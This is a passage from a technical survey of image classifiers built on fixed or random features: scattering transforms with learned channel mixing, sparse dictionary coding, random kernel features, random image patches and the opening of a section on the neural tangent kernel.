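The learned mixing also improves classification on a dataset it was not trained on. Oyallon and colleagues trained the layers on ImageNet, then fitted a linear classifier to their outputs on Caltech-101. Accuracy was 62.8% with the scattering features alone and rose to 76.5%, 80.1% and 82.9% after the first, second and third 1×1 convolutions.

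A second hybrid puts a ten-layer ResNet on top of a scattering transform with an 8-pixel window. On ImageNet, it has a top-5 error of 11.4% and a top-1 accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 68.9% top-1 for a ResNet-18 trained with the same settings. The hybrid has 12.8 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million. On CIFAR-10, a similar hybrid reaches 93.1%, compared with 95.7% for a wide residual network trained directly on pixels. These results show that the first few layers can be fixed, but they don't show that all spatial filters can be, because the trained layers contain 3×3 filters that also learn spatial patterns.

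### A learned dictionary

The 1×1 convolutions in the first hybrid improve accuracy, but no one had explained mathematically what they compute. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues replaced them with a single well-defined operation, sparse coding in a learned dictionary.

At each position, a learned linear step first reduces the scattering channels to a vector $\beta$ of 256 numbers. The dictionary $D$ is a matrix with 2,048 columns of length one, each of which is a pattern of scattering coefficients. The sparse code $\alpha$ describes $\beta$ as a sum of a few of these patterns:

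$$\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|D\alpha-\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_m\alpha_m$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. If the columns were orthogonal, the solution would be $\alpha_m = \max(D_m\cdot\beta-\lambda,\,0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, columns whose inner products with $\beta$ are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 would get coefficients 0.4, 0 and 0. But 2,048 columns in 256 dimensions cannot all be orthogonal, so the network approaches the solution in 12 steps:

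$$\alpha_n = \max\big(\alpha_{n-1}+D^T(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n,\ 0\big)$$

Each step adds a correction for the current code's reconstruction error, subtracts a threshold $\lambda_n$ and replaces negative values with zero. The threshold starts high and falls to $\lambda$. Since a step consists of matrix products and a rectifier, it is also a network layer, and gradient descent can use the labels to train $D$ and $\lambda$ together with the classifier.

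With a linear classifier, the sparse code raises top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 26.1% to 51.6%. With fully connected layers on top, it raises accuracy from 42.0% to 59.2%, higher than AlexNet's. The dictionary has only about 500,000 weights. The linear step before it has another 3.5 million, but replacing that step with one computed without labels lowers accuracy by less than two points.

The code is sparse, with about 4% of its coefficients non-zero, or some 80 patterns per position. The approximation $D\alpha$ differs from $\beta$ by about half of $\beta$'s norm, but the fully connected classifier still reaches 56.9% when it receives $D\alpha$ instead of the code. Most of what the code discards must therefore be variation that doesn't help to tell classes apart.

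Zarka, Thiry and colleagues prove that the 12-step scheme converges exponentially fast if $s\mu < 1/2$, where $s$ is the number of non-zero coefficients and $\mu$ the largest inner product between two columns. For the trained dictionary, $s\mu$ is about 60, so the theorem doesn't apply, but they measured a relative squared error of 0.02 after 12 steps. Accuracy rises by 3.6 points, to 62.8%, if gradient descent may choose a separate matrix in place of $D^T$. But the output then no longer minimises the formula above, so it loses that mathematical description.

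### Separation, concentration and the Fisher ratio

A linear classifier works well when the average features of different classes lie far apart and the images of each class stay close to their own average. The Fisher ratio measures both together. Shift the features so that their overall average is zero, and let $\mu_c$ be the average for class $c$, $C$ the number of classes and $\Sigma_W$ the average covariance within a class. The ratio is then

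$$\frac1C\sum_c\big\|\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\mu_c\big\|^2,$$

the squared distance of the class averages from the centre, in units of the spread within classes. For a single feature with two classes that have averages +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is $1/0.25 = 4$. Halving the standard deviation raises it to 16, and so does doubling the distance between the averages.

In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka and colleagues use a different operation for each of these two ways of raising the ratio. Rectified wavelets separate the class averages. Suppose a wavelet's output averages zero for both of two classes, but has a standard deviation of 1 for one class and 3 for the other. No linear classifier can use that difference, but a rectifier turns it into a difference in averages. If the output is normally distributed, its average after the rectifier is the standard deviation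 divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the class averages become 0.4 and 1.2.

Thresholding does the concentrating. It uses a tight frame, a matrix $F$ with at least as many rows as columns and $F^TF = I$, so that $F^T$ recovers the input exactly. The operation is

$$\Phi(x)=F^T\rho(Fx),\qquad \rho(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\max(|u|-\lambda,0).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the soft-thresholding $\rho$ turns 0.4 into 0 and −3 into −2. If the typical patterns of a class have a few large coefficients in the frame, and irrelevant variation adds only a little to every coefficient, thresholding removes most of the variation and keeps the patterns.

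Zarka and colleagues prove this for a model in which each class is a mixture of Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. Let $V$ be the variance of the cloud centres around their class average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each cloud in every direction. Before thresholding, the total variance within classes is $V+\sigma^2d$. Afterwards, it is at most $2V$ plus a term of order $\sigma^{2-1/s}\log d$, where $s>1/2$ measures how quickly the sorted coefficients of the centres decay. The noise term therefore grows with $\log d$ instead of $d$. Thresholding also hardly moves the class averages. The bounds aren't sharp enough to guarantee a particular Fisher ratio, and real photographs may not fit the model.

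### Learning at every scale

The dictionary network computes the whole scattering transform first and learns only what comes after it. Zarka and colleagues instead insert learned steps after every wavelet layer, and they add these steps in two stages.

The first stage replaces the fixed reductions of the plain tree with learned projections. After each wavelet layer and rectifier, a 1×1 convolution $P_j$ with orthogonal rows reduces the number of channels, and the next wavelets then filter the combined channels. The second stage follows each projection with a learned frame $F_j$ and a threshold, also applied across channels at a single position. The thresholds come from a formula and there are no learned biases before the last layer. Here are the results with a linear classifier on top:

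| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet top-1 error | ImageNet top-5 error | Fisher ratio, CIFAR-10 | Fisher ratio, ImageNet | Parameters, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scattering tree | 27.7% | 73.0% | 54.1% | 12 | 2.0 | 25.9M |
| Learned projections | 12.8% | 42.3% | 20.5% | 20 | 18 | 27.6M |
| Projections and frames, soft-thresholding | 8.0% | 31.4% | 11.6% | 43 | 51 | 31.2M |
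| Projections and frames, rectifier with threshold | 7.6% | 29.7% | 10.7% | 41 | 44 | 31.2M |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | 30.2% | 10.9% | – | – | 11.7M |

Learning the projections more than halves the error on CIFAR-10 and makes the network more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet. Adding the frames raises its accuracy to that of the ResNets or slightly above. The comparison between learned projections and the plain tree isn't perfectly controlled, because the learned networks also use more scales, with four instead of three on CIFAR-10 and six instead of four on ImageNet. Still, Oyallon and Mallat's hand-designed combination of angles had gained only about one point on CIFAR-10, so a gain of 15 points is unlikely to come from one more scale.

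Learned mixing works better after each wavelet layer than after the complete transform. Three 1×1 convolutions after the complete transform gave a top-5 error of 20.4%, even with several fully connected layers on top, while mixing after each wavelet layer gave 10.7% with only a linear classifier. Mixing after each layer creates combinations of channels that the plain transform never forms, and later wavelets can respond to spatial patterns in them.

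The Fisher ratio follows accuracy only roughly. Soft-thresholding gives a higher ratio than the rectifier with threshold on both datasets, but also slightly more errors. The ratio is more useful for seeing what each layer contributes. Zarka and colleagues measured it on the CIFAR-10 training images after each layer of their best network:

| Layer | 0 (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
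| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The odd layers contain wavelets, a rectifier and a projection, and the even layers contain a frame and a threshold. The first wavelet layer raises the ratio from 1.8 to 11, the largest relative gain. Every thresholding layer also raises the ratio, the last one from 25 to 40. The second wavelet layer lowers it from 13 to 11, which is possible because a projection discards dimensions.

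Fixing the wavelets doesn't reduce the number of weights to learn, because each channel that enters a wavelet layer comes out as 33, one for each combination of eight angles and four phases plus one local average. A projection from 512 channels to 512 therefore needs 33×512×512 weights, or about 8.7 million. The published layer sizes imply about 23.0 million weights in the ImageNet network's projections, 3.6 million in its frames and 4.6 million in its final classifier. The projections and frames, which mix the channels, thus hold roughly 85% of the total. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 11 million learned weights, about forty times as many as ResNet-20 has.

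The plain tree has nearly as many parameters as the network with learned projections, so parameter count explains little of the 31-point difference in their ImageNet error.

### Removing phase or shrinking amplitude

The best network in this series contains both rectifiers and thresholds, so we can't tell from its accuracy which of them matters more. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, separated their effects by working with complex numbers. A small shift of the image mostly changes the phase $\varphi$ of a wavelet output $z = |z|e^{i\varphi}$. The modulus removes the phase and keeps the amplitude $|z|$, which they call phase collapse. Soft-thresholding keeps the phase and shrinks the amplitude.

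Their network has one learned step per layer, a complex 1×1 convolution $P_j$ before the wavelets $W$:

$$x_{j+1}=|WP_jx_j|$$

A second version also passes on the wavelet output before the modulus, so that the next layer can use the phases if they help. This extra path is called a skip-connection. Guth and colleagues then swapped the modulus for four functions that change only the amplitude. The CIFAR-10 errors were:

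| Non-linearity | Without skip-connection | With skip-connection |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus (removes phase) | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Soft-thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% |
| Hyperbolic tangent of the amplitude | 40.7% | 19.2% |
| Sigmoid of the amplitude | 38.5% | 17.0% |
| Soft-sign of the amplitude | 39.9% | 19.5% |

Without the skip-connection, the networks that keep the phase do worse than plain scattering, despite their learned channel mixing. When the phases within each class are spread evenly, the average wavelet output of every class is zero. Changing only the amplitude leaves these averages at zero, whereas taking the modulus separates them.

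This doesn't contradict the gains from thresholding in the earlier network, which had rectified wavelets between its thresholds. Guth and colleagues argue that thresholding can help once, but repeating it without removing phases is nearly useless. To help, the second threshold would need a new basis in which the signal is sparser. For a signal with independent, evenly spread phases, they prove a limit on how far any change of basis can reduce the sum of the amplitudes, and they estimate numerically that this limit is about 11%.

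On ImageNet, the modulus network has a top-1 error of 35.9% without the skip-connection and 30.1% with it, the same as ResNet-18. "Phase Collapse in Neural Networks" concludes that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient for high accuracy. The experiments support sufficiency only if the network can also keep some phases, since it is almost six points worse without the skip-connection. The evidence for necessity consists of tests of a few alternative functions and theorems about simplified signals. The paper also repeats the test in a ResNet-18 with ordinary learned filters and no biases, where the top-1 error was 32.6% with rectifiers, 35.3% with absolute values and 50.0% with soft-thresholding. The order is the same as in the first test, although the absolute value is five points worse than the standard ResNet-18.

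With skip-connections, the scattering network with learned channel mixing has 62.8 million real parameters on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it has 83.1 million, compared with 0.27 million for ResNet-20.

### Eight spatial filters in a modern network

All these scattering networks reach at most about the accuracy of ResNet-18. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, tested a similar idea in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a much newer design. Each of its blocks applies one 7×7 filter to each channel separately and then mixes the channels with two 1×1 convolutions. Babaiee and colleagues had earlier found that the trained 7×7 filters fall into a few recurring shapes, and had reduced them to eight.

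Lindeberg and colleagues describe the eight filters with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur. One is a Gaussian blob, one sharpens the image, and six take differences between neighbouring positions after smoothing. A network restricted to these formulas was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with filters trained from scratch. Letting gradient descent adjust the amount of smoothing helped only marginally.

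The amounts of smoothing in these filters come from filters trained on labels, so they are not fixed features in the strict sense. The strided convolutions between the network's stages also combine neighbouring positions. Still, the result makes it less likely that fixed spatial filters are good enough only for older, weaker networks.

Most of such a network's weights are in the channel mixing even when the spatial filters are learned, which helps explain why fixing those filters lowers accuracy only slightly. In a block with 384 channels, the 7×7 filters have 18,816 weights, while a 1×1 convolution from 384 channels to 384 has 147,456. ConvNeXt's own 1×1 convolutions are larger still, because the first one increases the number of channels.

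### Reading the mixing matrices

Formulas define the wavelets in these networks, but no formula explains the values in the mixing matrices. Gradient descent learns these values, up to several million per matrix. Zarka and colleagues call the mathematical properties of the learned projections and frames a major open problem.

Researchers have made some progress in interpreting the first mixing layer, because each of its inputs is a scattering channel with a known scale and angle. Oyallon and colleagues took the weights of the first 1×1 convolution in their AlexNet-level hybrid and applied a Fourier transform along the angles. Most of the energy was at low frequencies, so the weights change slowly from one angle to the next, and the layer responds similarly when a small region of the image rotates. Setting 80% of the Fourier coefficients to zero, without retraining, lowered accuracy by only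 two points. The inputs to the second layer are learned mixtures of channels, so they no longer correspond to a particular scale and angle.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) takes scattering networks with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, and replaces their learned weights with random ones that have the same covariances, after aligning each layer with the one before. If the networks are wide enough, this preserves their accuracy. Individual weights then matter much less than the covariances, which record which combinations of input channels get large weights. The covariances describe a mixing matrix more simply than a list of its entries does, but they still have to come from a trained network.

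## Random filters and image patches

Filters can also be made without training by drawing their weights at random. A single random filter does not respond to any particular pattern, but averages over many are predictable, so two large sets of random filters give almost the same classifier. On CIFAR-10, such classifiers do about as well as wavelet scattering. They do much better if the filters are instead small patches cut at random from photographs.

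### How random features approximate a kernel

Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), wanted to use kernels without storing the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Their method draws $D$ random filters $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$, each with as many weights as the input $x$ has numbers. It then applies a fixed non-linear function $\varphi$ to the inputs and filters, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features $z(x)$. If each feature is divided by $\sqrt D$, the inner product for two inputs is

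$$z(x)\cdot z(y) = \frac1D\sum_{j=1}^D \varphi(x,\omega_j)\,\varphi(y,\omega_j).$$

This is an average over independent draws, so it converges to its expected value as $D$ grows. The expected value is a kernel that depends only on $x$ and $y$. A linear classifier on many random features therefore behaves almost like a kernel classifier, and the non-linearity and the distribution of the filters determine the kernel.

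Rahimi and Recht start from a kernel and look for filters that produce it. For the Gaussian kernel $K(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$, they draw the weights of each filter $\omega$ from a standard normal distribution and compute two features, $\cos(\omega\cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega\cdot x)$. Since $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, each filter contributes $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))$ to the average that approximates $K(x,y)$.

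The expected value of this cosine turns out to be the Gaussian kernel. The number $\omega\cdot(x-y)$ is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $s=\|x-y\|$. Write it as $sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and let $c(s)$ be the expected value of $\cos(sZ)$. Differentiating and then integrating by parts gives

$$c'(s) = -\mathbb E[Z\sin(sZ)] = -s\,\mathbb E[\cos(sZ)] = -s\,c(s).$$

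With $c(0)=1$, the only solution is $c(s)=e^{-s^2/2}$, which is the kernel. Intuitively, when two inputs are close together, $\omega\cdot(x-y)$ is near zero for most filters, so the cosines are near 1. As the inputs move far apart, the angles spread around the circle and the cosines cancel.

The same method works for any continuous kernel that depends only on $x-y$. If the kernel is scaled so that $K(x,x)=1$, its Fourier transform is a probability distribution by Bochner's theorem, and one draws the filters from that distribution.

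### How many filters are enough

Every term in the average lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

$$\Pr\big[\,|z(x)\cdot z(y)-K(x,y)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With 1,000 filters, the similarity of a given pair has at most a 1.3% chance of being off by 0.1 or more. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt D$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many filters. For the Gaussian kernel, the standard deviation of the error is $(1-K^2)/\sqrt{2D}$, which is 0.017 for a pair with similarity 0.5 and 1,000 filters.

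A classifier needs all its similarities to be accurate at once. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over all of them shows that about 5,300 filters keep every similarity within 0.1 of the correct value with 99% probability. Rahimi and Recht also prove a bound that holds for every possible pair of inputs in a region of limited size. The number of filters it requires is of order

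$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\sigma\,\ell}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an input, $\ell$ the diameter of the region and $\sigma^2$ the expected squared norm of a filter. This number doesn't depend on how many training examples there are.

A good approximation of the kernel doesn't always give a good approximation of the classifier. On the Adult dataset, with 32,000 training examples, 500 random filters gave an error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, while an exact support vector machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%. But on Forest Cover, with 522,000 examples, 5,000 filters gave an error of 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht attribute such differences to the classifier having to memorise many individual examples in some tasks. A second kind of random feature, which records the cell of a random grid that an input falls into, also reached 2.2%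 on Forest Cover, in 25 minutes compared with 44 hours for the exact method.

None of their datasets contained images. A Gaussian kernel on whole images compares pixels at the same position, so it is sensitive to shifts. Image classifiers therefore apply the filters to small patches at every position.

### Whitened patches

The standard design comes from Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They cut random 6×6-pixel patches from the CIFAR-10 training images. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 108 numbers. They subtract each patch's mean and divide by its standard deviation to remove differences in brightness and contrast, then whiten the patches.

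Whitening is useful because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Most of the variation between patches therefore consists of smooth changes in brightness or colour, and it swamps the fine detail when one measures the distance between patches. If $\mu$ is the average patch and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the patches, whitening replaces a patch $p$ with

$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(p-\mu),$$

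where the small constant $\lambda$ prevents the formula from blowing up directions with almost no variation.

Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 in the direction (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, and 0.1 in the direction (1, −1), where one brightens and the other darkens. With $\lambda=0$, whitening divides the first direction by $\sqrt{1.9}\approx1.38$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. Before whitening, the uniformly brighter patch (1, 1) is at distance 1.41 from (0, 0), twice as far as the edge patch (0.5, −0.5), which is at distance 0.71. After whitening, the distances are 1.03 and 2.24, so the edge patch is more than twice as far away.

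Coates and colleagues didn't use the patches themselves as filters in this first paper. They sorted them into clusters with the k-means algorithm and used the average of each cluster, called a centroid. At each of the 27×27 positions in an image, they compute the distance $z_k$ from the whitened patch to every centroid and set

$$f_k=\max(0,\ \bar z-z_k),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average distance. About half of the values are zero, and the rest are larger the closer the centroid is. Adding up each $f_k$ over the four quadrants of the image gives four features per centroid, or 6,400 features for 1,600 centroids, and a linear support vector machine classifies them.

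A classifier using k-means centroids as filters reached 77.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 79.6% with 4,000 centroids, better than any previously published result. Recording only the nearest centroid at each position lowered accuracy to 68.6%. The sparse auto-encoder and the sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, which are more complicated methods for learning filters without labels, reached 73.4% and 72.4%. The spacing of the filters across the image mattered about as much as how they were learned. Moving them in steps of two pixels instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points.

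(The design is still in use for testing methods that learn features without labels. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) learns features from whitened 6×6 patches of CIFAR-10 and evaluates them with a support vector machine.)

### Random patches instead of learned filters

Clustering is a form of training, even though it uses no labels. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested whether this training is necessary. They separated the choice of filters, which together form a dictionary, from the non-linear function that turns filter outputs into features, and tried many combinations of the two.

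One of the simplest functions, which was also among the best, computes two features for each filter $d_j$ and whitened patch $p$, $\max(0,d_j\cdot p-\alpha)$ and $\max(0,-d_j\cdot p-\alpha)$, with a fixed threshold $\alpha$. With this function and 1,600 filters, cross-validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.4% for the best learned dictionary, 78.1% for random patches and 73.2% for random noise. On the test set, the best learned dictionary reached 80.1% and random patches 79.1%.

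Coates and Ng suggest that the filters only have to cover the space of typical patches roughly evenly, so that every patch in a new image has a few filters nearby. They expect learning to matter more for small dictionaries, where each filter has to cover more of the space.

Whether patches work better than noise depends on the task. On NORB, a set of greyscale stereo images, the same function gave 93.6% accuracy with random patches and 93.1% with noise. On Caltech-101, where the inputs were SIFT descriptors rather than pixels, noise did better, with 66.6% against 64.3% for patches.

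Tu, Roelofs and colleagues (2016), in *Large Scale Kernel Learning using Block Coordinate Descent*, used patch features to test how far kernel methods can scale. They took only 512 random patches, which gave 4,096 features per image, and enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set to 500,000 images by adding altered copies. A linear model on these features had an error of 25.7%, and a Gaussian kernel on the same features reduced it to 16.4%. The full table of similarities between training images took up about 2 terabytes, which they spread over a cluster of 128 machines.

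This 9.3-point gain on identical features makes it more plausible that the Gaussian SVM also accounts for most of the gap between the linear and non-linear scattering pipelines on CIFAR-10.

A larger dictionary can make up for the lack of a second non-linearity. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images to check whether published accuracies hold up (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For the CIFAR-10 part of this work, which began with *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they wrote their own random-feature classifiers to compare with trained networks. According to Thiry and colleagues, a version with about 200,000 patches and a linear classifier reached 85.6% on the original test set. Cudaconvnet, an early trained network, reached 88.5% in the same study.

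### Coding by nearest patches

Thiry and colleagues simplified the method further and made it fast enough for ImageNet. Their features record only which dictionary patches are relatively close to each image patch.

The whitening formula comes from the mean and covariance of 6×6 patches, estimated from the training images. The dictionary consists of patches drawn uniformly at random from the whole training set and then whitened, plus the negative of each one, so that the features respond similarly to a pattern and its inverse.

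They then code the image by computing, at each position, the distance from the whitened image patch to every patch in the dictionary. The $Q$ closest dictionary patches get the value 1 and the others get 0. If $Q=2$ and the distances to five dictionary patches are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, the code is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $Q$ is 40% of the number of sampled patches, so the code marks many more patches than the term "nearest neighbour" suggests. Each value records only whether a dictionary patch is among the $Q$ closest, not its distance.

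The distances are easy to compute with a convolution. If $W$ is the whitening matrix, the squared distance between an image patch $p$ and a dictionary patch $d$ is

$$\|Wp-Wd\|^2=\|Wp\|^2-2\,p\cdot(W^TWd)+\|Wd\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every $d$, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the output of a linear filter with weights $-2W^TWd$, plus a constant. So the method is a convolutional network with one fixed layer, and its non-linearity compares the channels at each position with one another.

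The next step averages the codes over overlapping squares of 5×5 positions, moving three positions at a time. This leaves an 8×8 grid. With 60,000 patches and their negatives, each CIFAR-10 image has about 7.7 million features.

A plain linear classifier on so many features would need 77 million weights for ten classes. Thiry and colleagues instead standardise each feature and apply two convolutions. The first is a 1×1 convolution that reduces the channels to 128, and the second produces the class scores, which they average over positions. The two convolutions have no non-linearity between them, so the scores are still weighted sums of the features. This reduces the number of weights to about 15 million but makes training non-convex, because the effective weights are products of two learned matrices.

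Here are the CIFAR-10 results for linear classifiers on features of this kind:

| Filters | Number | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means centroids | 1,600 | 77.9% | Coates and colleagues |
| k-means centroids | 4,000 | 79.6% | Coates and colleagues |
| Random patches | 512 | 74.3% | Tu and colleagues |
| Random patches | 1,600 | 79.1% | Coates and Ng |
| Random patches | 2,048 | 82.5% | Thiry and colleagues |
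| Random patches | 10,000 | 85.6% | Thiry and colleagues |
| Random patches | about 200,000 | 85.6% | Recht and colleagues |
| Random patches | 60,000 | 86.7% | Thiry and colleagues |
| Random patches, soft coding | 60,000 | 86.9% | Thiry and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | 60,000 | 78.6% | Thiry and colleagues |

Soft coding, which replaces the zeros and ones with a smooth function of the distance, adds only 0.2 points. In the first experiments by Coates and colleagues, a softer code gained more than nine points over one that marked only the nearest centroid. A code that marks 40% of the dictionary already contains much more information than that baseline did.

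Some of Thiry and colleagues' improvement over Coates and Ng comes from training with flipped and shifted copies of the images. Without these copies, their version with 2,048 patches scored about two points lower, at roughly 80.5%, which is not far above the 79.1% that Coates and Ng got with 1,600 patches.

Adjusting the 2,048 filters to the labels by gradient descent lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. In a network with a single layer of small filters, random patches are apparently as good as learned filters, so the rest of the gap to trained networks must come mostly from the later layers. Adding one trained hidden layer after the patch features raised accuracy to 88.5%, close to AlexNet's 89.1%. This larger network is a hybrid, since its hidden layer learns from the labels how to combine features from neighbouring positions.

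### What the patches contribute

Each filter is a patch copied from a training image, so a dictionary of 60,000 patches holds about 6.5 million numbers taken from photographs. To measure how much this matters, Thiry and colleagues replaced the patches with Gaussian noise and kept the same labels, coding and classifier. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.6%.

More noise filters would probably not close this gap, since 60,000 of them do worse than 2,048 patches. Rahimi and Recht's argument about random features explains why. For any two image patches, the fraction of dictionary patches close to both converges, as the dictionary grows, to the probability that a randomly drawn filter is close to both. This probability is a kernel that depends on where the filters come from. Filters cut from photographs and filters made of noise therefore converge to different kernels, and the one based on photographs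 suits the task better.

Whitened patches have no correlations between pixels, and neither does Gaussian noise, so the two kinds of filter have nearly the same mean and covariance. The eight-point difference must therefore come from structure that correlations don't capture, such as sharp edges. The same reasoning applies to the five-point difference that Coates and Ng found. The 78.6% result may also depend partly on the training data. Thiry and colleagues describe only a change of dictionary, so the image patches were probably still whitened with a transform estimated from the training images.

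When Thiry and colleagues took the 2,048 patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The filters seem to depend on the statistics of photographs in general, so the patches could come from almost any large collection of pictures.

Patches are less useful as a starting point for training. *Pre-Warm* (2026) used them as the initial first-layer filters of ordinary networks, then trained the networks by gradient descent. Random patches gave no significant improvement on any of the colour datasets. Filters from a principal component analysis of the patches, which finds the directions in which they vary most, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with those for fixed dictionaries, since a layer with few filters that change during training has different requirements from one with thousands that stay fixed.

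### ImageNet

For ImageNet, Thiry and colleagues kept the dictionary at 2,048 patches and shrank the images to save computation. The main experiment used 64×64 pixels instead of the usual 224×224. A second one used 128×128 pixels and doubled the patch width from 6 to 12 pixels, so each patch covered the same part of the scene in more detail.

| Features | Resolution | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
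|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 224 | 18.9% | – |
| Wavelet scattering | 224 | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| 2,048 patches | 64 | 33.2% | 54.3% |
| 2,048 patches | 128 | 35.9% | 57.4% |
| 2,048 patches, soft coding | 128 | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| 2,048 patches and one trained hidden layer | 64 | 39.4% | 62.1% |

Patches at 64 pixels beat scattering at full resolution by seven points. Thiry and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all existing methods that don't learn a representation, but this depends on what counts as learning. Fisher vectors also use no labels before the linear classifier, and their top-1 accuracy of 54.3% is far higher than that of the patches, although they rely on much more elaborate hand-designed features and on larger images.

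AlexNet is about 20 points ahead of the best linear result. Low resolution can explain only part of the gap, because shrinking the images to 64 pixels typically lowers the accuracy of standard networks by 5 to 10 points. The small dictionary also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 2,048 patches to 60,000 added about four points, but Thiry and colleagues didn't have the computing power to try this on ImageNet.

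The small size of the patches doesn't fully explain the gap either. BagNet, a trained 50-layer network, computes its local features from areas of only 9×9 pixels, and Thiry and colleagues quote a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% for it. A trained network can therefore extract considerably more information from a small patch than a list of similar patches provides.

### Networks with random weights

Another method is to leave all the filters in an ordinary deep network at their random initial values and train only the last layer. The 18.9% for ImageNet in the table comes from such a network. Thiry and colleagues took the figure from *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) by Arandjelovic and Zisserman.

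Networks designed for random weights do better. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (Xue and Roshan, 2018) draws every filter weight from a normal distribution and keeps only the sign of each filter output, +1 or −1. It then averages the signs over the whole image, so each filter produces a single feature. In a one-layer network, this feature is the share of positions with a positive output minus the share with a negative one, so it measures how often a pattern occurs but not where.

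Xue and Roshan reached 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 random filters of 5×5 pixels and a linear support vector machine. Test accuracy kept rising as they added filters, even after the classifier had reached 100% on the training images. Two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40, did worse when they had random weights and only the last layer was trained. Adding a second layer of random 5×5 filters to Xue and Roshan's design lowered accuracy to 70.1%, perhaps because each filter in that layer receives only one channel and so cannot combine patterns across channels.

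Like the plain scattering transform, this network uses nothing from the training images before the final classifier. With a linear classifier, scattering reaches 72.3% on CIFAR-10, so the random filters are four points better, although they produce about ten times as many features. The wavelets seem to have no advantage here over a large enough number of random filters. On ImageNet, scattering does better than the random network that Thiry and colleagues cite, but that is an ordinary deep network. Xue and Roshan tested only a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and they mention the large number of features as an obstacle to using the full dataset.

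The exact values of random weights may not matter much. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025) compares normally distributed weights with weights that are randomly +1 or −1, in networks with up to five random layers. Both kinds of weights gave nearly the same accuracy on MNIST, but the tests used only 20 training images per digit.

Xue and Roshan also looked at which images were closest to each other in their random features. For a photograph of a bird, the closest matches had similar colours and backgrounds, but most weren't birds. When they used features from VGG16, a trained network, almost all the closest matches were birds.

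## The exact convolutional neural tangent kernel

A network with random filters and a trained last layer turns into a kernel classifier as the number of filters grows. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the same happens when gradient descent trains every layer, and gave a formula for the kernel. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, extended the formula to convolutional networks and computed the kernel exactly for all of CIFAR-10.

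### Linearising a two-layer network

Take a network with $m$ hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the input and applies a rectifier:

$$f(\theta,x)=\sqrt{\frac2m}\,\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ together. They start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ keeps the output at the same typical size for any width. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

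$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This expression is linear in the weights, though not in the image $x$. Apart from the starting output $f(\theta_0,x)$, it is a weighted sum of fixed features. The features are the entries of the gradient at the start of training, one for each weight, and gradient descent only has to find the change $\theta-\theta_0$.

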